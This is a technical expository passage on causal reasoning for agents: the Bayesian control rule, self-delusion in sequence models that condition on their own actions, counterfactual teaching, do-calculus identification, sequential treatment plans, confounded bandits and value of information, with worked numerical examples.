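This is the best predictor for a passive observer, but it leads an agent to self-delusion because the weights include the likelihood of the agent's own actions. The error comes from the objective, which weights each history by how often the tailored agent would produce it. The tailored agent acts as if it knew $m$, but the new agent has to produce its histories without knowing $m$.

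Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, compare the agent to a statistician who fits a model to data and then draws simulated data from the model. She would never treat the simulated data as further evidence. If she submits her simulation to the data source and it produces new data that depend on the simulation, she should learn from the new data, taking the simulation into account, but still give no weight to how likely the simulation itself was.

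The corrected objective treats all past actions as interventions. Let $\hat h_{t-1}$ be the history with its actions treated in this way, and let $R$ be a candidate agent. The contribution of the action at time $t$ is

$$C_m^{a_t} = \sum_{h_{t-1}} P(\hat h_{t-1} \mid m) \sum_{a_t} P(a_t \mid m, h_{t-1}) \log_2 \frac{P(a_t \mid m, h_{t-1})}{R(a_t \mid h_{t-1})}$$

Observations contribute terms of the same form. The minimisation then takes four steps.

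1. Split the logarithm of the fraction into a difference. Only the part with $R$ depends on the candidate.
2. Average over $m$, using Bayes' rule to replace $P(m)P(\hat h_{t-1} \mid m)$ with $P(\hat h_{t-1})P(m \mid \hat h_{t-1})$. For each history this leaves $-\sum_{a_t} P(a_t \mid \hat h_{t-1}) \log_2 R(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$ to minimise.
3. This quantity is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when $R(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$ equals $P(a_t \mid \hat h_{t-1})$.
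4. Expand $P(m \mid \hat h_{t-1})$ along the causal factorisation. Every past action now contributes a factor of 1.

The result is the Bayesian control rule:

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid \hat h_t) = \sum_m P(a_{t+1} \mid m, h_t)\, v_m(h_t), \qquad v_m(h_t) \propto P(m) \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(o_\tau \mid m, h_{\tau-1}, a_\tau)$$

The weights $v_m$ are the old weights $w_m$ without the action likelihoods, so they change only when an observation arrives. Each observation's likelihood depends on the action before it, so the agent still learns from the effects of its actions.

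To follow the rule, an agent can draw one $m$ at random according to the weights and then act as the agent tailored to $m$ would. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for choosing under uncertainty. In the two-round game, the agent draws "prize in box 2" with probability 0.8 and then acts like an expert who is right nine times in ten, so it again chooses box 2 with probability 0.74. Ortega and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling follows here from first principles and does not have to be justified as a heuristic.

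### When the rule finds the right policy

Ortega and Braun prove that, for a finite number of possible environments, two conditions are enough for the agent's action probabilities to converge to those of the right tailored agent. The first, boundedness, concerns the evidence against a wrong hypothesis $m$ when $m^*$ is the true one:

$$d_t(m^* \| m) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \ln \frac{P(o_\tau \mid m^*, h_{\tau-1}, a_\tau)}{P(o_\tau \mid m, h_{\tau-1}, a_\tau)}$$

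How fast this sum grows depends on the agent's current policy, and the agent switches between policies. Boundedness requires that, for any chosen set of time steps and any of the policies, the evidence gathered stays within a constant distance of its mean with high probability. The probability of the true hypothesis then stays above some positive level.

The second condition, consistency, is needed because two hypotheses may make identical predictions wherever their policies lead and differ only in places that neither policy visits. An agent following these policies may never tell the hypotheses apart. This is harmless if both recommend the same actions, but if they recommend different ones, the agent may never settle on the right policy. Consistency therefore requires that if a hypothesis is indistinguishable from the true one under the true hypothesis's policy, its own policy converges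 to that policy.

Boundedness is a very strong condition. With independent noisy observations, the sum's distance from its mean typically grows with the square root of time, so it doesn't stay within any constant bound. Even a bandit with two hypotheses and random rewards fails the condition if we apply it literally. Ortega and colleagues point to later work on convergence under broader conditions, including a 2016 proof that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in general environments.

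Ortega and Braun also tested the Bayesian control rule on bandits with ten levers whose payout rates were random, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. For each lever, the agent counts $r$ rewards and $f$ failures and draws a payout rate from a Beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $f+1$. It then pulls the lever with the highest draw. One comparison method usually pulled the lever that looked best and sometimes a random one, and it leveled off at pulling the best lever about 60% of the time. The other used Gittins indices, a classical method that computes in advance how much each lever is worth trying. It did better than the Bayesian control rule early on and about the same in the end, but its advance calculations took several hours, while the Bayesian control rule needed none.

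The other test was a Markov decision process on a 7 × 7 grid, in which the agent had to reach a goal that gave a reward of 2.5. One-way barriers along the route gave a reward of 1 per crossing and formed pockets that could trap an agent in a mediocre routine. Over ten runs, the control rule reached an average reward of 0.358 per step. R-learning, a method that learns to maximise average reward, reached 0.306 with the best of three exploration settings and 0.205 with the worst. The two R-learning agents with less exploration improved faster at first, but the control rule overtook them after about 125,000 steps. These results show that the rule works on small problems, but they provide little evidence of how much the causal correction contributes, because neither test includes an agent that conditions on its own actions.

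The control rule also does not maximise expected utility. In the second round of the prize-or-frog game, an agent that wants the prize should open box 2 every time and would be right 80% of the time. An agent following the control rule is right only 64% of the time, because it copies the expert's occasional mistakes and acts on a random draw from its beliefs.

The difference can be much larger. Ortega and Braun describe two environments, one that gives a reward only after $k$ consecutive actions of type A and another only after $k$ of type B. A Bayes-optimal agent, which plans to maximise expected utility under its uncertainty, tries one type $k$ times in a row and then knows which environment it is in. The control rule gets no evidence until a reward arrives, so it picks A or B with equal probability at every step and needs about $2^k$ steps. For $k=10$ this is about 1,000 steps instead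 of 10. Sticking with one draw for several steps would help here, but it can fail when the environment changes over time. Treating actions as interventions gives the agent correct beliefs but does not determine how it should act on them.

### Does reinforcement learning already avoid the error?

One might object that this distinction isn't needed in practice. Textbooks on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to obtain reward, use $P(o \mid a)$ without any do-operator, and the programs don't wrongly treat their own actions as evidence about the environment.

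Ortega and colleagues explain that in standard reinforcement learning the agent is outside the probabilistic model. An action has no probability and serves as an index that selects one distribution from a family, such as $P_1(o)$ for opening box 1 and $P_2(o)$ for opening box 2. Updating on an action and its outcome therefore already leaves out the action's likelihood. Dawid's refusal to assign a probability to taking an aspirin has the same effect. Ortega and Braun add that when a decision maker picks the policy with the highest expected utility, that policy has probability 1, so conditioning on it is the same as intervening.

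The objection holds for standard reinforcement learning, where the notation for conditioning stands for an intervention, but only while actions stay outside the joint distribution. A system that learns one distribution over whole recordings of behaviour includes actions in that distribution, and their probabilities reflect what the recorded people knew. And if a designer estimates $P_1$ and $P_2$ from somebody else's recorded choices, a confounder can distort the estimates, whatever the notation.

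### Sequence models used as agents

A language model is such a system. It learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the words before it, and the people who wrote its training text knew things that the text doesn't state. When the model generates text, it conditions on its own earlier output in the same way as it conditions on text from any other source.

Suppose a user supplies the words $x_1$ and $x_3$, and the model itself generated $x_2$ in between. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the writers knew. Ortega and colleagues show that the correct belief about $\theta$ is proportional to the prior times the likelihoods of the user's two words only, with the likelihood of $x_3$ still conditional on $x_2$. Ordinary conditioning adds a third factor, $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$, as if an informed person had written $x_2$. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Limitations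 of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. Somebody asks a model who wrote a research paper. The model assigns no name a high probability but happens to produce "Maxwell". In the training text, people who name an author usually know who it is. The name is now part of the input, so the model elaborates on its guess by predicting text in which Maxwell is the author.

Conditioning on its own actions makes no difference to an agent if the model observes everything that guided the expert, or if the expert's choices never depended on the hidden variable. It makes little difference if the observations reveal the hidden variable almost completely. In the two-round game, suppose a look into the box is right with probability 0.99 instead of 0.8. After one frog, the conditioning agent gives box 1 a probability of 0.08 instead of the correct 0.01, but it opens box 2 next with probability 0.83, close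 to the intervening agent's 0.89. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains because observations there reveal most of what is hidden. They expect it to be serious where observations are ambiguous and the agent can't collect more of them.

A larger model or more recordings of the same kind won't remove the error, because the model's predictions about the expert are already correct. Either change would only make those predictions more precise.

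### Factual and counterfactual training signals

Training can teach a model to treat its own actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues propose a scheme for cases where an expert is available during training. A simulator draws $\theta$ and reveals it to the expert but not to the model. The model predicts what the expert would do, draws an action from this prediction, and carries it out. The expert then says what they would have done at that point. The model's loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the expert's answer. The trainer discards the answer, and the game continues from the model's action.

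This is called counterfactual teaching because the signal concerns an action that nobody carried out. Observations use ordinary, or factual, training, in which the model predicts what it will observe and the loss depends on what it actually observes.

The two-round game shows why this works. At first the model opens box 1 half of the time, wherever the prize is. When it opens box 1 and sees a frog, the prize is therefore in box 2 in 80% of games, and the expert's answer for the next round is box 2 in 74%. A model that minimises its loss learns to give box 2 a probability of 74%. In the expert's own games, when the expert opens box 1 and sees a frog, the prize is in box 1 in 69% of games, and the expert opens box 1 again in 65%. A model trained on those games instead learns to give box 1 a probability of 65%. Both models receive the same input, "box 1, frog", but learn different responses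 because different players produced the histories.

Ortega and colleagues prove in general that, once training has converged and if the model is flexible enough, its action probabilities equal $Q(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_1, \dots, a_t), o_1, \dots, o_t)$, where $Q$ describes the expert and the task. One technical condition is that the training algorithm must not pass gradients back through the sampled action; otherwise the model would adjust its choice to reduce later losses.

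The scheme resembles DAgger, an earlier method in which an expert labels the situations a student gets into. DAgger is meant to correct a student that drifts into unfamiliar situations, so it matters less as the student's predictions improve. In this scheme, the expert's labels remain necessary however accurate the predictions are.

In a conversation, either party may produce any word, so a model would have to learn two versions of each word, one for observing it and one for generating it. Three binary symbols would then have $4^3 = 64$ possible histories instead of $2^3 = 8$.

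The scheme also fails when there are only recordings and no expert to ask. If the recorded expert opened box 2 and the model picks box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with box 1 can't replace it, because the prize may have been in a different place in that game. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described this as an open problem and concluded that a solution would need assumptions about the hidden variable.

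### Retraining on the model's own games

Douglas and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs no expert. They had a model act, recorded what happened, and trained it further on the results. The model's choices in its own games reflect no hidden knowledge, so the false link between choice and outcome should disappear from the data.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock made up of 15 switches. The first ten positions of the secret code were the same in every game, and the last five varied at random. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code, so whenever an expert changed one of the last five switches, it ended up in the right position. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned this pattern, and when it played, it wrongly predicted that its own guesses would open the lock. The researchers measured this delusion by the relative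 entropy between the predicted and true probabilities of success. Retraining on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced it from 1.386 to 0.177. The share of correct solutions hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, as one would expect, since accurate beliefs about a guess don't reveal the code.

Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model trained on its own text would only confirm its delusions. This is compatible with the padlock result, because the padlock games record how the world responded to each guess. Generated text may contain the claim that Maxwell wrote the paper without anything to show whether it is true.

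Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden variable is the player's skill. In their example, a player picks diamonds or hearts three times. Picking diamonds all three times always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random and is then asked for a winner's moves. Two thirds of the winners in the data started with hearts, so the model starts with hearts two times out of three. If it started with diamonds, it would pick diamonds twice more and always win. It often starts with hearts because most players in the data who started with diamonds later picked hearts and lost, a mistake the model wouldn't make.

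Each round of retraining on the agent's own winning games doubles the odds that it starts with diamonds, so the probability goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that, for finite decision problems of this type, repeating the procedure leads to an optimal policy as long as the original players had some chance of trying every action in every state.

In an experiment on tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. However, the measured incoherence for these games rose from 4.48 to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from greater coherence.

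Douglas and colleagues suggest that the methods that turn language models into assistants, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, may work partly by reducing these errors, since they train a model on its own outputs. That is plausible, but both experiments used small networks and artificial games, not full-scale language models. Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers might deliberately leave the errors in place to limit what a powerful model can do. This safeguard looks fragile, because 2,000 steps of further training removed most of the delusion in the padlock game.

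## When can the effect of a plan be computed from someone else's actions?

An agent that treats its own actions as interventions still has to learn their effects. If it can't experiment, it may have only records of what other people did and what happened next. Those records may leave out people's reasons for acting.

The effect of a plan can be computed from records of someone else's actions when the effect is identifiable from those records. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) calls an effect identifiable if any two models that satisfy the same assumptions, such as a shared graph, and agree on the distribution of the recorded variables also agree on the effect. The do-calculus can sometimes show that an effect is identifiable even when back-door adjustment isn't available.

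### The three rules

Let $X$, $Y$, $Z$ and $W$ be disjoint sets of variables in a causal graph $G$. The graph $G_{\overline{X}}$ is $G$ without the arrows into $X$, and $G_{\underline{X}}$ is $G$ without the arrows out of $X$. We use $\perp$ for d-separation.

Rule 1 says when an observation is irrelevant:

$$P(y \mid do(x), z, w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}}$$

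This is the ordinary d-separation test, applied to the graph that remains after the intervention on $X$.

Rule 2 says when setting a variable has the same effect on our predictions as seeing it:

$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), z, w) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}\underline{Z}}$$

Without the arrows out of $Z$, only back-door paths still connect $Z$ to $Y$. The condition requires $X$ and $W$ to block all of them.

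Rule 3 says when an action is irrelevant:

$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}\,\overline{Z(W)}}$$

Here $Z(W)$ contains the members of $Z$ that are not ancestors of anything in $W$ in the graph $G_{\overline{X}}$. It leaves out ancestors because a known effect of $Z$ is evidence about the causes of $Z$ only when nobody sets $Z$.

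Now suppose the hospital never recorded severity, but its treatment works only by raising the level $M$ of a substance in the blood. In this made-up extension of the example, the level is high in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, regardless of severity. The arrows are $T \to M \to R$, with the hidden severity $S$ pointing to both $T$ and $R$. Deriving the effect of $T$ on $R$ takes five steps.

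1. Split by blood level: $P(r \mid do(t)) = \sum_m P(r \mid do(t), m)\,P(m \mid do(t))$.
2. By Rule 2, $P(m \mid do(t)) = P(m \mid t)$. The only back-door path from $T$ to $M$ runs through $R$, which is a collider.
3. By Rule 2 again, $P(r \mid do(t), m) = P(r \mid do(t), do(m))$. With $T$ set, no back-door path from $M$ to $R$ is open.
4. By Rule 3, this equals $P(r \mid do(m))$, because $T$ affects $R$ only through $M$.
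5. Back-door adjustment for $T$ gives $P(r \mid do(m)) = \sum_{t'} P(r \mid m, t')\,P(t')$.

Putting these together,

$$P(r \mid do(t)) = \sum_m P(m \mid t) \sum_{t'} P(r \mid m, t')\,P(t')$$

The calculation no longer involves severity. Among patients with a high blood level, 67% of the treated and 88% of the untreated recover; among those with a low level, 31% and 64% do. Half of the patients got the treatment, so setting the level high gives a recovery rate of 0.775 and setting it low gives 0.475. Treating everyone then gives 0.75 × 0.775 + 0.25 × 0.475 = 0.70, and treating nobody gives 0.55. Adjusting for severity produced the same figures. This method is called front-door adjustment.

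Pearl conjectured that the three rules are enough to derive every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta (2006) proved this in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, as did Shpitser and Pearl independently. If an effect is identifiable, some finite sequence of the rules, together with ordinary probability, turns it into an expression without do(). If no sequence does, two models exist with the same graph and the same records but different effects, so a better statistical method would not help. Huang and Valtorta also show that Rule 1 is redundant, since one can turn the observation into an action by Rule 2 and then delete it by Rule 3.

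The calculus is complete only relative to a given graph. A wrong graph gives a wrong formula, and a further assumption, such as linear equations, can identify effects that the graph alone leaves open. The records must also contain the cases that the formula refers to. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the hospital would have no data on untreated severe patients. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026), which extends the calculus to records of a selected part of the population, finds that the rules are not sound without such positivity conditions.

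### Two treatments in sequence

Most plans involve several actions, and the people whose actions were recorded usually chose later ones in response to what happened after earlier ones. *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Pearl and Robins, 1995) gives an example from AIDS care, in which doctors give a patient the drug bactrim at two times, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The drug prevents a kind of pneumonia, $Z$, and may also improve survival, $Y$, in other ways. Doctors can cure the pneumonia, so it has no direct effect on survival, but it is a sign of a weak immune system, which does affect survival. Doctors consider the patient's history, which nobody recorded, when deciding on the first dose, and whether the patient has had pneumonia when deciding on the second.

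Pneumonia is therefore an effect of the first dose and a cause of the second. Ignoring it leaves open a back-door path from the second dose, through pneumonia and the immune system, to survival. But adjusting for it in the usual way distorts the effect of the first dose. Patients who got pneumonia despite the drug tend to have weaker immune systems than patients who got it without the drug, so comparing the two groups makes the drug look worse than it is. In graphs where $Z$ does affect the outcome, holding it constant would also hide any benefit the first dose has through $Z$.

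The solution is to adjust for $Z$ only when dealing with the second dose. The rules give

$$P(y \mid do(x_1), do(x_2)) = P(y \mid x_1, do(x_2))$$

by Rule 2, because with the arrows into $X_2$ removed, no back-door path from $X_1$ to $Y$ is open. This holds even if the unrecorded history also influenced the pneumonia, since that path meets the arrow from the immune system at a collider. Splitting by $Z$ gives

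$$P(y \mid x_1, do(x_2)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x_1, z, do(x_2))\,P(z \mid x_1, do(x_2))$$

Rule 3 removes do($x_2$) from the last factor, because the second dose comes too late to affect $Z$. Rule 2 turns do($x_2$) into $x_2$ in the other factor, because $X_1$ and $Z$ block every back-door path from $X_2$. The result is

$$P(y \mid do(x_1), do(x_2)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x_1, z, x_2)\,P(z \mid x_1)$$

Here is the same structure with made-up numbers and with recovery as the outcome. After the first treatment, 30% of patients have symptoms. Doctors give the second treatment to 90% of the patients with symptoms and 20% of those without. Among patients who get both treatments, 50% of those with symptoms recover and 90% of those without. The effect of the plan "give both treatments to everyone" is

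$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.78$$

The recorded recovery rate among patients who got both treatments is lower. These patients make up 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 of those who had the first treatment, and 0.27/0.41, or 66%, of the patients who got both had symptoms. The recovery rate for patients who got both is therefore 0.66 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.9 = 0.64.

A single adjustment gives a third answer. Suppose that half of all patients got the first treatment and that 70% of those who did not had symptoms. Then half of all patients in the records had symptoms, and the back-door formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. This formula uses $P(z)$ where the sequential formula uses $P(z \mid x_1)$, so it counts symptoms that the first treatment would have prevented.

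For $n$ actions the formula becomes

$$P(y \mid do(x_1), \dots, do(x_n)) = \sum_{z_1, \dots, z_n} P(y \mid z_1, \dots, z_n, x_1, \dots, x_n) \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(z_k \mid z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}, x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

This is a version of the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins derived in 1986 by counterfactual reasoning. Pearl and Robins add a graphical test for which variables to use. Each $Z_k$ must consist of non-descendants of $X_k$. Together, $Z_k$ and the earlier actions and covariates must d-separate $X_k$ from $Y$ once we delete the arrows out of $X_k$ and the arrows into all later actions. One choice of $Z_1$ can rule out every valid choice of $Z_2$, even though another $Z_1$ would have worked. One can avoid this by using, at each step, all the recorded non-descendants of $X_k$ that are ancestors of $X_k$ or $Y$ in the graph with those arrows deleted. If any sequence passes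 the test, this one does. Some plans that fail the test are still identifiable by other methods.

A plan can also be a policy, such as "give the second treatment only to patients with symptoms". In the example, we replace $x_2$ by the value that the policy assigns to each $z$. If patients without symptoms recover 95% of the time when they get only the first treatment, the recovery rate under this policy is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.815, which is higher than when everyone gets both treatments. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* shows how to obtain such expressions with existing algorithms for identifying causal effects.

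### When the reason for acting is hidden

If a hidden confounder links an action to an outcome that the action also affects directly, the rules of do-calculus can't remove the do(). The standard remedy is a randomised trial. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a case in which even a perfect trial doesn't show the agent which action is best given the one it was inclined to take.

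A casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. A player's choice between them depends on whether the player is drunk and whether a machine is blinking, though players don't realise this. The machines detect both conditions and adjust their payout rates accordingly. All four combinations of these conditions are equally common.

| Player | Blinking | M1 pays | M2 pays | Player's natural choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
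| sober | no | 0.10 | 0.50 | M1 |
| sober | yes | 0.50 | 0.10 | M2 |
| drunk | no | 0.40 | 0.20 | M2 |
| drunk | yes | 0.20 | 0.40 | M1 |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors run a trial that assigns players to machines at random. In this trial, each machine pays out 30% of the time, so the casino passes.

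The trial measures $P(\text{win} \mid do(\text{M1}))$ and $P(\text{win} \mid do(\text{M2}))$ correctly. But the inspectors assigned machines at random and ignored which machine each player was inclined to play, the only available clue to the hidden variables. A player who is about to pull M1 is in the first or last row of the table, where M1 pays 0.15 on average and M2 pays 0.45. For a player about to pull M2, M1 pays 0.45 and M2 pays 0.15. The best policy is therefore to play the machine you are not inclined to play, which wins 45% of the time.

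An agent with inclination $x$ should choose the action $a$ that maximises $E[Y_{X=a} \mid X=x]$. This quantity is counterfactual because it concerns what $a$ would yield for someone who was going to do $x$. With two machines, it can be computed from the records and the trial. Half of the players in the trial of M1 would have chosen M1 anyway, and the records show that such players win 15% of the time. For the average to be 30%, the other half must win 45% of the time. With three or more machines, the trial still gives only one average per machine, which is not enough to determine the two or more unknown payout rates that contribute to it. The experimenter then has to ask for each player's inclination before randomising.

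This is compatible with treating one's own actions as interventions. In a causal influence diagram, the inclination is a chance variable that the hidden causes influence, and an information link runs from it to the decision. The agent treats the inclination, but not the action it finally chooses, as evidence about those causes, so it avoids self-delusion.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 games each and measured regret, the expected winnings lost compared with a player who sees the hidden variables. Standard Thompson sampling had an average regret of 150, the same as guessing. Taking the player's inclination into account reduced this to 11, and also starting from the casino's records reduced it to 0.9. Most of the gain therefore comes from using the inclination, although the records save some exploration. In another game, M1 looked better in the records (0.40 against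 0.15) and M2 looked better in a trial (0.375 against 0.35). The regrets for the same three methods in that game were 84, 13 and 5.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, in bandits of this kind, the best policy that uses the inclination is never worse than the best one that doesn't, since an agent can always ignore its inclination. Without hidden confounders, the two policies are equally good. They also point out that replacing a human decision maker with an automated system may lose the information in the human's inclination, so it can help to keep asking the human for it.

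The approach requires an agent whose inclinations depend on the hidden variable. A program that picks levers from its own tally of wins has no such inclinations. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) raises another obstacle in medicine, where overruling what a patient or doctor wants is often impossible or unethical. The paper proposes using data on whether patients comply with their assigned treatment as partial information about the hidden variable.

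### Choosing what to set

So far the agent has known which variables it would set. In *Structural Causal Bandits*, Lee and Bareinboim (2018) let the agent choose them and found that controlling more variables can make the outcome worse.

Suppose that in the chain $Z \to X \to Y$, $Y is the reward and a hidden fair coin $U$ influences both $Z$ and $Y$. Let $Z = 1-U$ and $X = Z$, and let $Y$ be 1 if $X$ and $U$ differ and 0 otherwise. If the agent doesn't intervene, $X$ always differs from $U$ and the reward is always 1. If the agent sets $X$ to either value, $X$ matches $U$ half the time and the average reward falls to 0.5. The reward falls because $X$ normally depends on $U$ through $Z$, while the agent sets $X$ without any information about $U$.

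Which sets of variables are worth trying depends on the graph. Some are redundant: once the agent has set $X$ in this chain, setting $Z$ as well changes nothing, by Rule 3. Among the sets with no redundant member, Lee and Bareinboim keep those that give the highest attainable reward in at least one model with the given graph. For the chain, these are:

| Hidden common cause of | Worth trying |
|---|---|
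| nothing | set $X$ |
| $Z$ and $Y$ | set $X$, or set nothing |
| $X$ and $Y$ | set $X$, or set $Z$ |
| both pairs | set $X$, set $Z$, or set nothing |

If the reward $Y$ shares no hidden cause with any of its ancestors, the agent only needs to consider setting all of $Y$'s parents. Otherwise, the agent can find a candidate by first removing everything from the graph except $Y$ and its ancestors. Starting with $Y$ alone, it adds every variable that a hidden common cause links to the current set, directly or through a series of such links, then adds all descendants of the set, and repeats both steps until the set stops growing. The parents of the final set that lie outside it form its border, and setting the border is always worth trying. The agent finds the other candidates by cutting the arrows into some variables and repeating the procedure. Setting a group of variables is worth trying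 if and only if that group is the border the procedure finds after cutting the arrows into that group.

In the second row of the table, the territory grows from $Y$ to include $Z$ and then $X$. Nothing lies outside it, so the border is empty and the agent should consider doing nothing. Cutting the arrow into $X$ shrinks the territory to $Y$ and makes $X$ its border.

In a simulation of the third row, the best action was to set $Z$ to 0. Over 1,000 rounds of Thompson sampling, an agent that always set both variables never took this action and lost 272. An agent that tried every combination lost 43, and one restricted to the useful sets lost 16. In a larger graph, the restriction cut the number of options from 243 to 16.

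These results assume that the agent knows the graph. Records often fit several graphs, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) handles this by keeping any set that might be best in at least one of them. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee list a complete characterisation for interventions that respond to observed variables as an open problem. An agent with a wrong graph may never discover the mistake. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day to make the sun rise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never has a reason to change its mind or skip the ritual.

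### Learning from records alone

Records often come from a population that differs from the one the agent will face. If only the share of severe cases differs, the agent can keep the effects within each group and weight them by the new shares. In a second hospital where 80% of patients are severe, treating everyone would yield 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and treating nobody would yield 0.40. Pearl's general criterion is that the effect carries over if the rules of the do-calculus can separate the do() terms from the variables that mark differences between the populations. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) covers the harder case in which the population changes and the records also omit a confounder.

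When an effect isn't identifiable, records can still limit it to a range. In the casino, half of the recorded players chose M1, and 15% of them won. The records don't show how the other half would have done on M1. If they had all lost, the payout rate under do(M1) would be 0.075, and if they had all won, it would be 0.575. The true value, 0.30, lies in between, and further games by ordinary players wouldn't narrow the range.

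*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this kind of reasoning to sequences of decisions. Its method computes a lower bound on the value of each action from the records and picks the policy that does best in the worst environment compatible with those records. This policy has a performance guarantee, but a bound that allows for arbitrary confounding can be too loose to be useful.

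Assuming a limit on the confounding narrows the range. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a parameter that caps the selection bias hidden factors can cause, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case welfare under that cap. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of how a hospital might report such a result, that a policy improves survival by 2–8% under plausible confounding, and suggests acting only if the lower bound exceeds a threshold. The right cap can't be determined from the data, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about how much the doctors knew that isn't in the records. Proxies for the hidden variable can also give valid intervals for a policy's value under suitable structural assumptions, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), though these intervals are wider than unconfounded data would give.

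If the agent can experiment later, even confounded records can save it time. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses them to build extra reward signals that guide later trial and error. The difficulty it addresses is considerable, since in one of its tests a standard algorithm that couldn't see part of the state performed less than half as well as one that saw all of it.

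## What does an agent gain by observing, and what will it respond to?

An agent may know exactly what each of its actions does and still choose badly because it doesn't know the situation it is acting in. A causal influence diagram lets us work out what the agent would gain from knowing more and which changes in the world would change its decision. These two questions can have different answers for the same variable.

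### What a look at the coin is worth

Suppose a fair coin has landed and an agent calls it heads or tails, getting a utility of 1 if the call is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the agent can see the coin, an information link runs from the coin to the call, and the best policy is to call the side that is showing, which gives an expected utility of 1. Without the link, every policy has an expected utility of 0.5, so seeing the coin adds 0.5.

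In general, let $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ be the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in the model $\mathcal{M}$, and let $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ be the same model without the information link from $X$ to the decision $D$. We call the observation $X$ material if deleting its link lowers the best attainable utility:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D})$$

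Value of information, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966, extends this to variables that the agent doesn't yet observe. We add the link $X \to D$ if it is missing and compare the model with the link to the model without it:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) - \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D})$$

A new information link, like any other, can't start from a descendant of the decision. Adding the link never lowers a single agent's maximum expected utility, since the agent can ignore what it sees.

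Observing a variable may not help the agent, even if the variable predicts the outcome well. In the hospital example, severe patients recover much less often than mild ones. But the best policy is to treat everybody whether or not the doctor can see who is severe, so the recovery rate is 0.70 either way. Severity would be material if the treatment harmed mild patients. If 70% of them recovered with treatment and 80% without it, the best policy for a doctor who could see severity would be to treat only severe patients, with an overall recovery rate of 0.65. A doctor who couldn't see severity would do best to treat everybody, with a rate of 0.60.

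The value of an observation also depends on what else the agent observes. Suppose the agent can't see the coin, but two friends each report truthfully how it landed. Taking away one report doesn't lower the agent's expected utility because the other remains, so neither report is material. Taking away both lowers it by 0.5.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an observation could be worth when the payoffs are unknown. The measure is the largest factor by which extra information can multiply the attainable payoff, over all non-negative payoffs. In the paper's example, a used car is equally likely to be good or a lemon, and a conclusive inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff. For agents that forget nothing, the largest factor from perfect information is always a whole number. However, deciding whether it reaches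 a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Testing an observation on the graph

Asking whether an observation could be worth anything at all is easier, and needs only the graph. Let $U^D$ be the utility nodes that are descendants of the decision, and $Pa^D$ the decision's parents, which are the agent's observations. An observation $X$ is nonrequisite if

$$X \perp U^D \mid (Pa^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

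An observation $X$ is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility that the decision can affect. The agent then gains nothing by observing $X$ in any model with that graph. To test a variable that the agent doesn't observe, we first add a link from that variable to the decision.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. The path forecast ← weather → grass is open, so the forecast may be useful. No open path leads from the newspaper to the grass, so the newspaper is nonrequisite.

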